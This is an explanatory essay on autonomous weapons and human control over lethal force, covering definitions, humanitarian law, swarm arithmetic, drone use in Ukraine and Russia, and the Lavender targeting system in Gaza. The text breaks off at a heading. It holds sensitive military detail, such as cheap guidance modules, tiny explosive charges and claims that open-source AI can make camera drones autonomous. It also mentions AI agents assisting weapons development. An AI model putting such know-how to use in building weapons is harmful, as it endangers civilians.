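# Large-scale automated warfare and the case for human judgement over lethal force

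## What autonomous weapons are and what human judgement over force means

An autonomous weapon is one that identifies, selects and attacks targets by itself after a person activates it. UN documents usually call it a "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. Armed forces have owned simple ones for decades, mostly guns and missiles that shoot down other missiles. Cheap drones and artificial intelligence (AI) have since widened the range of targets such weapons could attack and increased the number a small staff could launch, so a few people might fight on a scale that once took an army. Many states want binding rules that keep human judgement over lethal force, as do the Holy See, many philosophers and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and works to protect victims of armed conflict. Other states, including some of the strongest military powers,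 say existing law is enough.

### One weapon, from launch to strike

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. It stays over an area until its sensor detects a radar, then dives on it. Its Israeli manufacturer, IAI, describes it as fully autonomous, according to Eurasia Review's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and Israel has exported it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

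People make several decisions before a Harpy takes off. A commander decides that the enemy's air defences are worth attacking and chooses the area and the time. Someone sets the target profile, which is the pattern the sensor has to match. For this type of weapon, the pattern is the radio emissions of certain kinds of radar. Then someone gives the order to launch.

After that the aircraft flies to its area and circles. A receiver picks up signals and software compares them with the profile. When a signal matches, the aircraft dives and the warhead explodes. No person has chosen that particular radar or looked at what stands next to it.

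The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes the same sequence for all autonomous weapons. A person activates the weapon, sensors measure something in the surroundings (heat, shape, speed, weight, sound, a radio signal), and a match with a generalised profile triggers the strike. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person will set the weapon off, or exactly when and where. The ICRC also objects to saying that the weapon "decides". It holds that the person who launches the weapon always makes the decision to attack and is accountable for it.

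That is a sensible way to keep a person legally accountable, but the commander decided only on a type of object, an area and a period of time. If the radar's crew parks it beside a clinic an hour after launch, a pilot watching a screen might hold fire. A weapon that recognises its target only by radio emissions cannot take the clinic into account.

The gap is fairly narrow for the Harpy. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places it among weapons that make the final selection within limits people have already set, rather than weapons that search large areas for something to attack. Most of the argument is about how wide the gap may grow.

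### Drones, software and mines

A remotely piloted drone has no crew on board, but it is not autonomous, because a pilot on the ground finds the target on a video feed and fires.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans, which a person then approves or rejects. The ICRC excludes such software from its definition of autonomous weapons because a person must still act on the proposal before a strike happens. In practice, this distinction depends on whether that person has the time and information to disagree.

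Landmines are harder to separate from autonomous weapons. A mine that explodes under a footstep has a sensor and a crude target profile (enough weight on the plate), and no person chooses the victim. The ICRC calls such mines rudimentary autonomous weapons, and *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), also counts them among weapons with autonomous functions. Unlike a Harpy, which searches for its target, a mine stays where somebody put it until the victim comes to it. Mines also have their own treaties, so a new agreement on autonomous weapons could exclude them without leaving them unregulated.

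Some drones can become autonomous weapons in mid-flight. Ukrainian firms sell modules that take over an attack when jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. If the pilot had already marked a tank and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, the ICRC would not call the weapon autonomous, because its definition excludes "locking on" to a target that a person has defined beforehand. The drone does meet the definition if the software finds its own target after the link drops.

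### Why the boundary is disputed

The United States Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon almost as the ICRC does, as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Government experts at the UN agreed on similar wording in September 2026. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and object that it is far too broad. It covers missile interceptors and anti-radar missiles that have been in service for decades and, read literally, even a trained combat dog.

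The older systems matter most here, because they work well and navies and armies will not give them up. A close-in weapon system is a ship's rapid-fire gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles, and active protection systems defend tanks in a similar way. Both can engage targets without a person choosing them. By the ICRC's account, forces mostly use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can step in. The ICRC is worried about the move towards swarms (groups of drones that coordinate with one another instead of each being steered by a person), AI in targeting, and attack weapons with a longer list of possible targets.

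The definition also doesn't depend on AI, since a pressure plate is enough to meet it. Engineers can write down a radar's radio signature and inspect it afterwards, but a target profile that software has learned from pictures is much harder to read. Wood and colleagues give the example of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile that can pick up fixed targets by itself in an emergency. Its algorithm learned from more than 800,000 frames, which they calculate would fill less than ten hours of film.

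One response to an over-wide definition is to define "autonomous" more strictly. British military doctrine of 2017 reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the government to state that it had no such weapons and wanted none. Lundgren and Wood object to definitions that ensure no autonomous weapons exist. They also object to any that require a weapon to rewrite its own rules in the field, because such a weapon could not pass the legal review that states must give new arms, so the definition would settle the debate about a ban in advance. This is a good point, but it fits their main target loosely. That definition, by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, mentions the rewriting of rules only as something a weapon *may* be able to do.

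A total ban using the broad definition would outlaw every warship's missile defence, while one using the narrow definition would forbid nothing that anybody is building. So it makes more sense to keep the broad definition and argue about the kinds of weapon it covers. The most contested kind is the anti-personnel autonomous weapon, which is designed or used to target people directly.

### What the law already requires

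International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever weapons are used. States reaffirmed in 2019 that it applies to autonomous weapons, and the legal argument is mainly about three of its duties.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Soldiers riding to the front in a requisitioned utility truck are a lawful target, but a family fleeing in the same model is not. The duty also protects enemy soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

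Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, destroying one radar truck does not justify bringing down a block of flats full of people.

Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing the less harmful weapon, giving warning and calling off the attack. If a school bus pulls up beside an army lorry that a crew is about to strike, and the strike would now do excessive harm to civilians, the crew must call it off if it still can.

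All of these depend on facts that change by the minute, and the user of an autonomous weapon has to assess them before activating it. The ICRC concludes that a commander must be satisfied about every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. That seems manageable in open sea when the target is the sonar signature of a type of military submarine, because a merchant ship is unlikely to match it. It seems much harder when the targets are people. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands can resemble, in sensor data, one who is about to shoulder it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses immunity from attack if he does it to help the enemy, but not if he does it to sell them, and a camera can't detect his motive.

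The ICRC argues from cases like these that it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It bases this argument on what a profile can contain and gives no measured error rates, so its conclusion depends on the assumption that profiles will stay crude.

The Martens clause supplements the specific duties. Named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, it keeps people whom no treaty covers under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The clause is relevant here because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether it could make a weapon unlawful by itself or only guides the interpretation of existing rules. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* reports on a meeting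 where participants discussed whether the clause's two standards could allow a machine to hold power over life and death. Their main objections were loss of human agency, loss of dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility. These are ethical concerns, and the clause offers a way to bring them into law.

### Where states discuss it

States have discussed the question mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties began holding annual informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2017 they turned these meetings into a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

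The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block what all the others want, but the rule also keeps the states that build the weapons in the negotiations. Under this rule, the CCW restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but most states still found them too weak. In 1997 they agreed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty, which several military powers have never joined. The CCW's review conference in November 2026 gave the experts on autonomous weapons two more years and left open whether the outcome will be binding, as the Turkish broadcaster A News reported.

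### Judgement, control and human values

The UN experts use "human judgement and control" to mean that people decide on and limit what an autonomous weapon does. Campaigners and many states prefer "meaningful human control", a stronger standard that requires a person to understand, decide on and be able to stop a use of force. An officer who launches a Harpy has exercised judgement, but if he cannot follow the aircraft or call it back, he hardly has control in the stronger sense.

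Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at an earlier stage cannot replace control while the weapon is in use, and that designers may have to slow weapons down enough for people to intervene. A ship's gun facing a missile seconds away could not do its job if it had to wait for approval of each shot. The ICRC would allow such guns under supervision, with limits on where they operate and what they target. The disagreement is therefore about how specific the human decision must be and how long before the strike a person may make it.

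The reasons for wanting that decision at all usually go under the name of "human values", a phrase that can mean almost anything. In this debate it means four things:

- the worth of each person, which on this view requires that somebody recognise a human being as one before killing him;
- mercy and conscience, the capacity of a soldier who may lawfully shoot to decide not to;
- responsibility, so that someone can answer for a death to a court and to the family;
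- restraint in war, which has depended in part on the number of people a government must persuade to fight, and on the time that takes.

Objectors to autonomous weapons often conflate the claim that machines will kill the wrong people with the claim that machines should not choose whom to kill, even when they choose correctly. These claims need different evidence. The ICRC's 2021 position lists the risk of harm and the difficulty of complying with the law separately from the ethical objection to replacing human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes".

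The claim about error is empirical and compares autonomous weapons with frightened and exhausted soldiers. If a machine did better than they do, the same reasoning would count in its favour. The claim would give no grounds for objecting to a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier and always recognised surrender. The claim about choice would still apply to such a weapon, and no test on a firing range could confirm or refute it. Its defenders have to explain what a person adds to a killing that would have happened anyway, and why the commander who launched the weapon has not already added it. They also have to account for artillery, since a gunner who shells a map reference does not pick his victims one by one either.

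Neither claim covers restraint in war. Even weapons that never made mistakes and were used by conscientious officers could make wars easier to start and let a few people carry out very large attacks.

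## How removing the operator removes a limit on the size of an attack

A drone pilot can attack one target at a time, so an army needs about a thousand pilots to hit a thousand targets at once. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons remove this limit. He made the argument to diplomats at the CCW in 2015 and repeats it in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology. He thinks both sides of the debate have spent too long on whether such weapons would hit the wrong people and too little on how many people they could hit.

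A weapon with nobody aboard can be far smaller than a tank or a soldier with a gun. Russell describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, which could kill a person at close range. A Swiss government drone centre tested a three-gram charge on a model head in 2018 and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving. Factories could make such drones cheaply, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. Because none of them needs a supervisor, somebody could send them all at once.

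Russell calls this scenario speculative, and a million drones would barely fit in the container. A forty-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, which is roughly two matchboxes of space per drone, with no room for packing or a launcher. His point would still hold with a hundred thousand drones per container.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, argues in *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* that an army needs twice as many soldiers to fire twice as many guns, while one person could activate a swarm of any size.

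### The arithmetic

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose O operators each fly one drone at a time, an engagement takes t minutes, and each drone has a probability p of hitting its target. Each operator gets through 60/t engagements an hour, so

hits per hour = 60pO/t

If 100 operators each take 15 minutes per engagement, and each engagement has a 50% chance of a hit, they average 200 hits an hour. Buying more drones would not raise this rate, because all the operators are already busy.

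Suppose the same army instead launches W autonomous weapons with the same chance p of hitting. The expected number of hits is pW, so 5,000 weapons give 2,500 hits. This number no longer depends on how many operators the army has. The army would need 1,250 pilots to match it within an hour. Its 100 pilots would take twelve and a half hours, and by then the enemy could have moved, hidden or brought up more guns.

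The simple version overstates the effect of the autonomous weapons in two ways. First, it assumes that no two of them attack the same vehicle. If there are N = 2,500 vehicles in the area and each weapon picks one at random, some vehicles will be picked several times and others not at all. The expected number of vehicles hit is then about N(1 − e^(−pW/N)), or roughly 1,580. Weapons that share information can avoid some of this waste, which is one reason armies want swarms.

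It also assumes that launching takes no time. If a crew of two needs five minutes to arm and launch each weapon by hand, 100 crews need just over four hours to launch all 5,000, which is only three times as fast as the pilots. An attack on the scale Russell describes therefore requires automatic launching as well as automatic targeting.

If the 100 operators stay but software finds the targets and flies the drones, so that a person spends one minute approving each strike, the formula gives 3,000 hits an hour, more than the autonomous launch achieved. Automation therefore raises the limit on the size of an attack long before it removes the operator. Whether a one-minute approval amounts to a decision is a separate question.

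### What bombers could already do

Small numbers of people could kill on a huge scale long before drones existed. On one night in March 1945, about 300 American bombers, each carrying about eleven men, burned a large part of Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people, or around thirty for every airman. An attack on a fixed place also does not need a pilot to steer the weapon, since a cruise missile or a long-range drone can fly to coordinates entered before launch.

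The number of operators limited attacks on particular people and vehicles whose positions nobody knew in advance, because someone had to look for each one. A few crews could destroy a district, but killing only certain people there took many soldiers or pilots, each of whom could see what they were doing.

Russell writes that a properly programmed swarm could kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or all the members of an ethnic or religious group, and leave the buildings standing. Software would certainly make mistakes in sorting people this way, but a government intent on massacre would not be deterred by an error rate that made the weapon unlawful. Russell also points out that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, and that sending three can make up for failures.

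He adds that deaths in a conflict fought with such weapons could rise from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line. This distinguishes them from nuclear weapons but hardly from artillery, which can also kill in gradually increasing numbers.

The argument about scale also affects the claim, defended by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, that autonomous weapons would spare civilians. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) objects that this claim assumes the weapons would be used only in the situations soldiers face now, which is like assuming that armies use cruise missiles only where they once used spears. A weapon with half a soldier's error rate kills more civilians in total if an army uses it three times as often. The objection is sound, but both positions rely on forecasts, the objection on how armies would behave and Arkin's claim on what engineers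 can build.

### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Russell took his argument to the public in 2017 with *Slaughterbots*, a short film funded by the Future of Life Institute. In the film, an arms executive demonstrates tiny drones that recognise faces, and unknown attackers then use them against the US Congress and university students. When Russell showed it at the CCW, the Russian ambassador told him such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, objected a month later that something as simple as chicken wire would defeat the drones in the film.

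Russell had called such drones weapons of mass destruction, a term that usually covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Kallenborn (2020) examined the label in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre. He defines a swarm as drones that respond to one another's signals, and calls many drones that fly at the same time without exchanging information "drones en masse". He classes one kind of swarm as a weapon of mass destruction, the kind whose drones carry weapons, move by themselves and choose their own targets. He argues that a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands would probably have to be of this kind, because nobody could supply an operator for each attack drone.

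He first argues for the label based on the amount of harm a swarm can do. A swarm can be any size, so it can exceed any threshold for mass casualties. His example is 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles. Ten thousand piloted aircraft with the same weapons would also exceed the threshold, so the amount of harm cannot be what makes a swarm special. He finds nothing special in how swarms kill, since drones use ordinary explosives and bullets rather than disease, poison or radiation.

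His remaining argument is moral. Software could not reliably tell a rifle from a rake, or a farmer with a rifle from a soldier, so he concludes that such a swarm would be indiscriminate, like poison gas when the wind changes. He accepts that better technology may solve the problem, and quotes a 2012 forecast that even limited discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to 50 years. Software in Ukraine already recognises tanks, vehicles and infantry, but that is much easier than determining whether an armed man is a combatant, or has been wounded and can no longer fight.

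Russell and Kallenborn therefore use the same label for nearly opposite reasons. Russell fears that the weapons will be selective, while Kallenborn fears that they won't be. Both could be right for now, because a camera can pick out men of roughly military age without showing which of them are fighting. But Russell's reason is the better one to rely on, because it gets stronger as recognition improves, while Kallenborn's gets weaker.

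Calling swarms of armed drones weapons of mass destruction would have some legal effect. Treaties ban such weapons from the seabed and from orbit without defining the term, and Kallenborn argues that the bans would then cover these swarms. He also expects the label to influence decisions about going to war. In a 2012 poll, 17% of Americans wanted military involvement in Syria, but 63% said they would if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. Critics of the term, whose case he describes in War on the Rocks, reply that before the Iraq war it made chemical and biological weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear ones. Using it for both a dozen armed drones and a hundred thousand would invite the same confusion. A cap on the number of engagements would deal with scale more directly.

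### Jamming, air defence and cost

Jamming is the obvious defence against a piloted drone because it cuts the radio link. It does little against a weapon that doesn't need a link, which is a main reason armies want autonomy. Jamming can still disrupt a swarm whose members exchange data. An attacker can avoid this by making each weapon work alone, but the weapons will then duplicate strikes, as in the example above.

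Defenders can also shoot the drones down, burn out their electronics with microwaves or catch them in nets. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. If a defence stops 80% of the 5,000 hypothetical weapons, the expected hits fall from 2,500 to 500, and the attacker needs 25,000 weapons to restore the original figure. Whether the larger attack is worthwhile depends on the price of a drone compared with the price of a shot, so defenders prefer guns and lasers, which cost less per shot than missiles.

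One simulation in Kallenborn's study pitted eight drones, four of them Harpys, against an American destroyer. The drones overwhelmed its defences and would probably have scored four hits, though jamming could cut that number considerably. Destroyers are also among the best-defended targets, and Kallenborn thinks dispersed infantry and crowds of civilians would be the easiest to kill. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he allows that states might "just hang nets everywhere" if slaughterbots became common. Russell told Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* that he expected countermeasures such as electromagnetic weapons or clouds of defending drones, but said "we don't want to find out" whether anything would work against millions of attackers.

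Range and payload also limit an attack. Small drones run on batteries, and even modest winds can interfere with their cameras. Larger ones fly further and carry more, but cost more and are easier targets for ordinary air defences. The shoe-polish tin would have to start close to its victims, so somebody would first have to get the container there.

Jack Watling, a land-warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, doubts that armies will pay for the full scenario. In RUSI's *Are drone swarms the future of aerial warfare?* he lists what each drone would have to do (pick out individuals, process the data, communicate with the others, navigate a city) and calls the result "very expensive". His argument is weaker when the targets are vehicles or fuel tanks, because guidance modules for those now cost very little in Ukraine. Finding one person in a city is harder, and those prices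 don't show what it would cost.

### How much of Ukraine's drone war is autonomous

Most of the available figures come from Ukraine and from people with a stake in the war. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones carry out over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure includes piloted drones, so it does not measure autonomy.

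The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, and its forces bought 10,000 with AI functions, about 0.5% of that output, according to the report's figures as cited in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

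The most useful of these functions is terminal guidance, which finishes an attack on a target that the pilot has already marked. According to CSIS, it raises the hit rate of small piloted attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. These estimates come from interviews, not a controlled trial, and some interviewees make drones for a living. One firm sells a suitable module for $50 to $100.

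If the estimates are right, putting the middle of each range into the formula shows that 100 pilots taking 15 minutes per attack would go from 60 hits an hour to 300. A person would still pick every target, but each pilot would make five times as many hits.

The accounts for 2026 describe wider use but don't give a share. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says many of Ukraine's drones can lock on to a target. His statement appears in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian summary of a Business Insider report. Ukraine also hopes autonomy will let one person run several systems at once, because its army is smaller than Russia's.

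The number of long-range drones is also growing. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that President Volodymyr Zelensky wants to increase the number Ukraine sends against targets in Russia from just over 300 a day to 1,000. She counts 96 Russian attack drones and seven missile drones in a raid on 28 August 2026. The hypothetical launch of 5,000 drones is about fifty times the size of that raid, but only five days' supply at the rate Zelensky wants.

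An attack with no soldiers on the ground can still need many operators, so headlines about robot warfare can mislead. In 2026 Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry, and that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months. CSIS found that people steered the ground robots by remote control in a similar operation near Kharkiv in December 2024.

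### Attacks in which no person chose the target

CSIS called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration, and Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew the same conclusion from more than a dozen interviews. Several cases reported since 2020 may be exceptions, and the evidence for them varies widely.

The best-known reported use of autonomous weapons was in Libya. A 2021 UN report described an attack there the year before, in which Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones were used against retreating fighters. Russell treats this as autonomous use, but the phrase he quotes from the report, "hunted down and remotely engaged", could equally describe a piloted attack.

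In its "Spider's Web" operation in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in trucks and says it hit 41 aircraft. When some drones lost their signal, Ukraine says, software kept them on a planned route and detonated their warheads once it detected a target. People had chosen the bases and the type of target, though perhaps not each aircraft.

The Hornet, a Ukrainian loitering munition, comes closest to the attack Russell describes. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). That would make the Hornet an autonomous weapon on the usual definition. Zhluktenko, however, says the Hornet stays in touch with its operator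 through a satellite terminal and uses target lock when a steep dive breaks the connection. Both accounts may be true of different missions, but Brown's statement that Ukraine can launch such attacks does not establish how often it has done so.

Investigators have examined the physical evidence most closely in a Russian case. On 6 July 2026 a small drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city close to the front, and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* cites a New York Times report that operators had sent the drone to the station and that it then selected a target by itself, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and blew up there.

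Ukrainian specialists pointed out that the Russian drones they examined had no antennas for remote control. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that this alone proves little, because a drone without antennas might be following a programmed route. The specialists found stronger evidence in the memory of a small computer, which held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the system had learned to attack. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from photographs that the computer was its Jetson Orin, a civilian product costing a few hundred dollars. The two drones the newspaper's reporters saw were unexploded and came from earlier attacks, so part of the case is inferred from similar weapons.

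The people who examined the wreckage were also on one side of the war. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that, if the findings hold up, these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type. Her caution seems right. There is good evidence that Russia is testing weapons that choose among objects of a given type, but somewhat weaker evidence about what happened in that attack.

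None of these cases is clearly a swarm in Kallenborn's sense. He wrote in 2020 that nobody appeared to have used a true swarm in combat. In *Swarming Drones*, he later wrote that Israel became the first state to do so in May 2021. Hundreds of Hornets that each look for their own target would be drones en masse rather than a swarm, although the effect on a column of trucks might be the same.

By November 2026, armed drones able to strike independently had been used in a few places but not widely deployed, according to activists cited in Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. These activists want a ban and have reason to stress how far the weapons have spread, so their admission is somewhat more credible. Experts disagree about how long use will remain limited. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian specialist expects drones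 to keep human operators in the short and medium term, because a drone that makes an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger its own side or civilians. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will completely eliminate targeting by humans.

### American, Chinese and Russian programmes

Euromaidan Press puts American and Chinese spending on fully autonomous weapons in the billions of dollars. The best-documented swarm tests are fairly old. The US Department of Defense announced in January 2017 that it had flown 103 unarmed microdrones together, and the US Navy has tested a swarm of four drone boats. An Air Force plan running to 2036 included swarms to attack targets and suppress air defences. Chinese companies had flown 1,000 rotor drones and 119 fixed-wing drones by 2020. Flying 1,000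 drones to make pictures in the sky shows that software can coordinate them, but not that they could find targets under fire.

When Kallenborn wrote, Russian companies had only hinted at secret swarm projects. Most of what is known about Russia's current work comes from Ukrainian accounts of wreckage. Ukrainian officials describe two attack drones with Jetson Orin computers, the V2U and the MS001, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. They say the V2U compares its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground to navigate without GPS. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin in a new cruise missile, the S-71M.

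### Spread to armed groups

A weapon that needs few operators would be especially valuable to small organisations. The Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul. In January 2018, thirteen drones made of plywood and tape, with bombs strapped to them, attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it stopped all of them. The group that claimed the attack said it had destroyed an air-defence launcher, but Kallenborn could not confirm this.

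In 2020 he knew of no armed group with a true swarm, and he thought such groups would find communication between drones particularly hard to build. A group that only wants to kill a crowd could do so without drones that communicate. *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (Russell, 2022) argues that open-source AI and light onboard computers are enough to turn a camera drone into an autonomous weapon, and that the software will inevitably spread once somebody has written it. Russell told Breaking Defense that colleagues said they could build a drone to enter a building, find an individual and kill him "as a class project". Making thousands that work is much harder than building one in a laboratory, and armed groups also need a supply of explosives.

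Even so, export controls look like a weak barrier. The Kargu drones reached Libya during a complete UN arms embargo. The computer in the S-71M was made in March 2025, after Western states restricted such exports to Russia, and Nvidia says it cannot track what resellers do with its products. A lack of programming skill may also become less of an obstacle. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that Russian operators are handing whole weapons-development workflows to AI agents.

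## When people approve targets chosen by software

An officer with one minute to decide on a strike prepared by software may have full authority to reject it but lack the time or evidence to use that authority. The Holy See similarly argues that nominal supervision does not amount to control.

The public seems to care whether a person or software makes the decision. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Support fell as the software took over more of the decision, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. A preference for human control makes little sense if the person who approves the strike isn't really deciding anything.

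### From data to strike

Suppose an army collects phone records, drone footage and informers' reports from a city. Software compares one man's records with those of known fighters and gives him a score of 83 out of 100. Officers have set the threshold at 80, so his name goes on a list. A reviewer opens the entry and approves it, other staff choose a weapon and a time, and an aircraft bombs the building where his phone is.

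The data may be wrong before the software processes it. For example, a fighter may have sold his phone last month. If nobody recorded the sale, the software turns the outdated record into a number that looks more precise than the report it is based on.

People set the threshold at 80, though the reviewer may never see it. If a commander runs short of targets and lowers it to 70, the list gets longer, and the added names are probably wrong more often than the earlier ones. A reviewer who sees only a name and a recommendation can't tell whether the score was 81 or 99. If the software also can't show which records produced the score, he has nothing specific to check, and he won't find out about the phone even if he distrusts the score.

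The volume of targets makes this worse. A reviewer may have 200 names waiting and a commander who wants 50 strikes by morning. Approving a name takes one click, while rejecting it probably means writing an explanation. If the last 50 names all looked fine, the reviewer will expect the next one to be fine too. Psychologists call this automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as over-reliance on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it.

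More people handle the target after the reviewer, but they may add less protection than they appear to. A lawyer may check whether bombing a fighter's home is lawful without asking whether the man is a fighter, and the aircrew gets coordinates. Each of them can do their job properly while assuming that someone earlier established who the man was.

### How many errors get through

If software proposes n targets, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, then

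wrongful strikes = n × e × (1 − c)

In this example, which uses invented figures, software proposes 1,000 targets and 10% of them, or 100, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors approve 20 wrong targets, while reviewers who catch only 10% approve 90.

At 20 seconds per target, one person can review 1,000 targets in under six hours. At ten minutes per target, the same review takes about 167 hours of work. About 21 people working eight-hour shifts could finish it in a day, and an army that can pay for 1,000 air strikes can afford to employ them.

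If the same army had previously prepared 50 targets by hand, with the same 10% error rate and reviewers who caught 80% of the errors, it would have made one wrongful strike. The number rises to 90 because there are twenty times as many targets and the reviewers miss four and a half times the share of errors. Even with the earlier, more careful review, the longer list would have led to 20 wrongful strikes. Wrongful deaths can therefore rise sharply even when a human approves every target.

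Better software could offset this by lowering the error rate, e. With the hasty review, e would have to fall from 10% to about 2.2% to bring wrongful strikes from 90 back down to 20.

More time only helps with errors that the reviewer could discover. We can write c as s × d, where s is the share of errors visible in the material on his screen and d is the chance that he notices a visible error. If only a quarter of the errors are visible and he notices 90% of those, c is 0.225, and about 78 of the 100 wrong targets get through despite an excellent reviewer. Another hour with the same screen would hardly change that. To catch more errors, he needs a different source of information, such as a recent photograph.

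### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army used software of that name to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets (Abraham, 2024). His evidence came from six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identified only by initials.

According to the sources, the Lavender software rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. It marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, and the total depended on the rating threshold that officers set. During the first weeks of the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists and did not require them to check why the software had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. In the excerpt in Longreads (2024), one source described the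 human role as a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in a little over five 40-hour weeks.

Checking the target's sex catches women listed by mistake, since the armed wings have no women in them. It can't catch a male police officer or aid worker whose records resemble a fighter's, or a man who has inherited a fighter's phone. If one in ten wrong entries were women, a flawless check of sex would give c = 0.1, the figure for a hasty check in the example above.

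The sources also gave a figure for e, saying that officers had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct, so roughly 10% were wrong. If that rate held across all 37,000, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. It may not have held, because a lower threshold for marking people would let in more errors. The investigation doesn't give the number of marked people who were killed.

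The army rejected this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army said that the software's output was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants at all and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It added that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

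These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described its rules, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of a war in which commanders wanted many targets quickly. A directive that requires independent examination doesn't show that anyone had time for it. But the accounts of six anonymous officers can't establish how common the 20-second check was across the army, or how long the practice lasted.

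Later inquiries have mostly left that question open. In September 2024 Human Rights Watch argued that Israel's digital targeting tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and in November a UN committee criticised AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight. Neither body had the Israeli army's records of scores and approvals, which would be needed to trace particular deaths to the software.

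Those records would still not show how much of the harm Lavender caused. The officers said that commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that the army often bombed these men at home with their families. People chose that policy, and it would have killed many civilians even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone. But the army could not have applied it to so many homes without a system that produced targets so quickly.

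### The school at Minab

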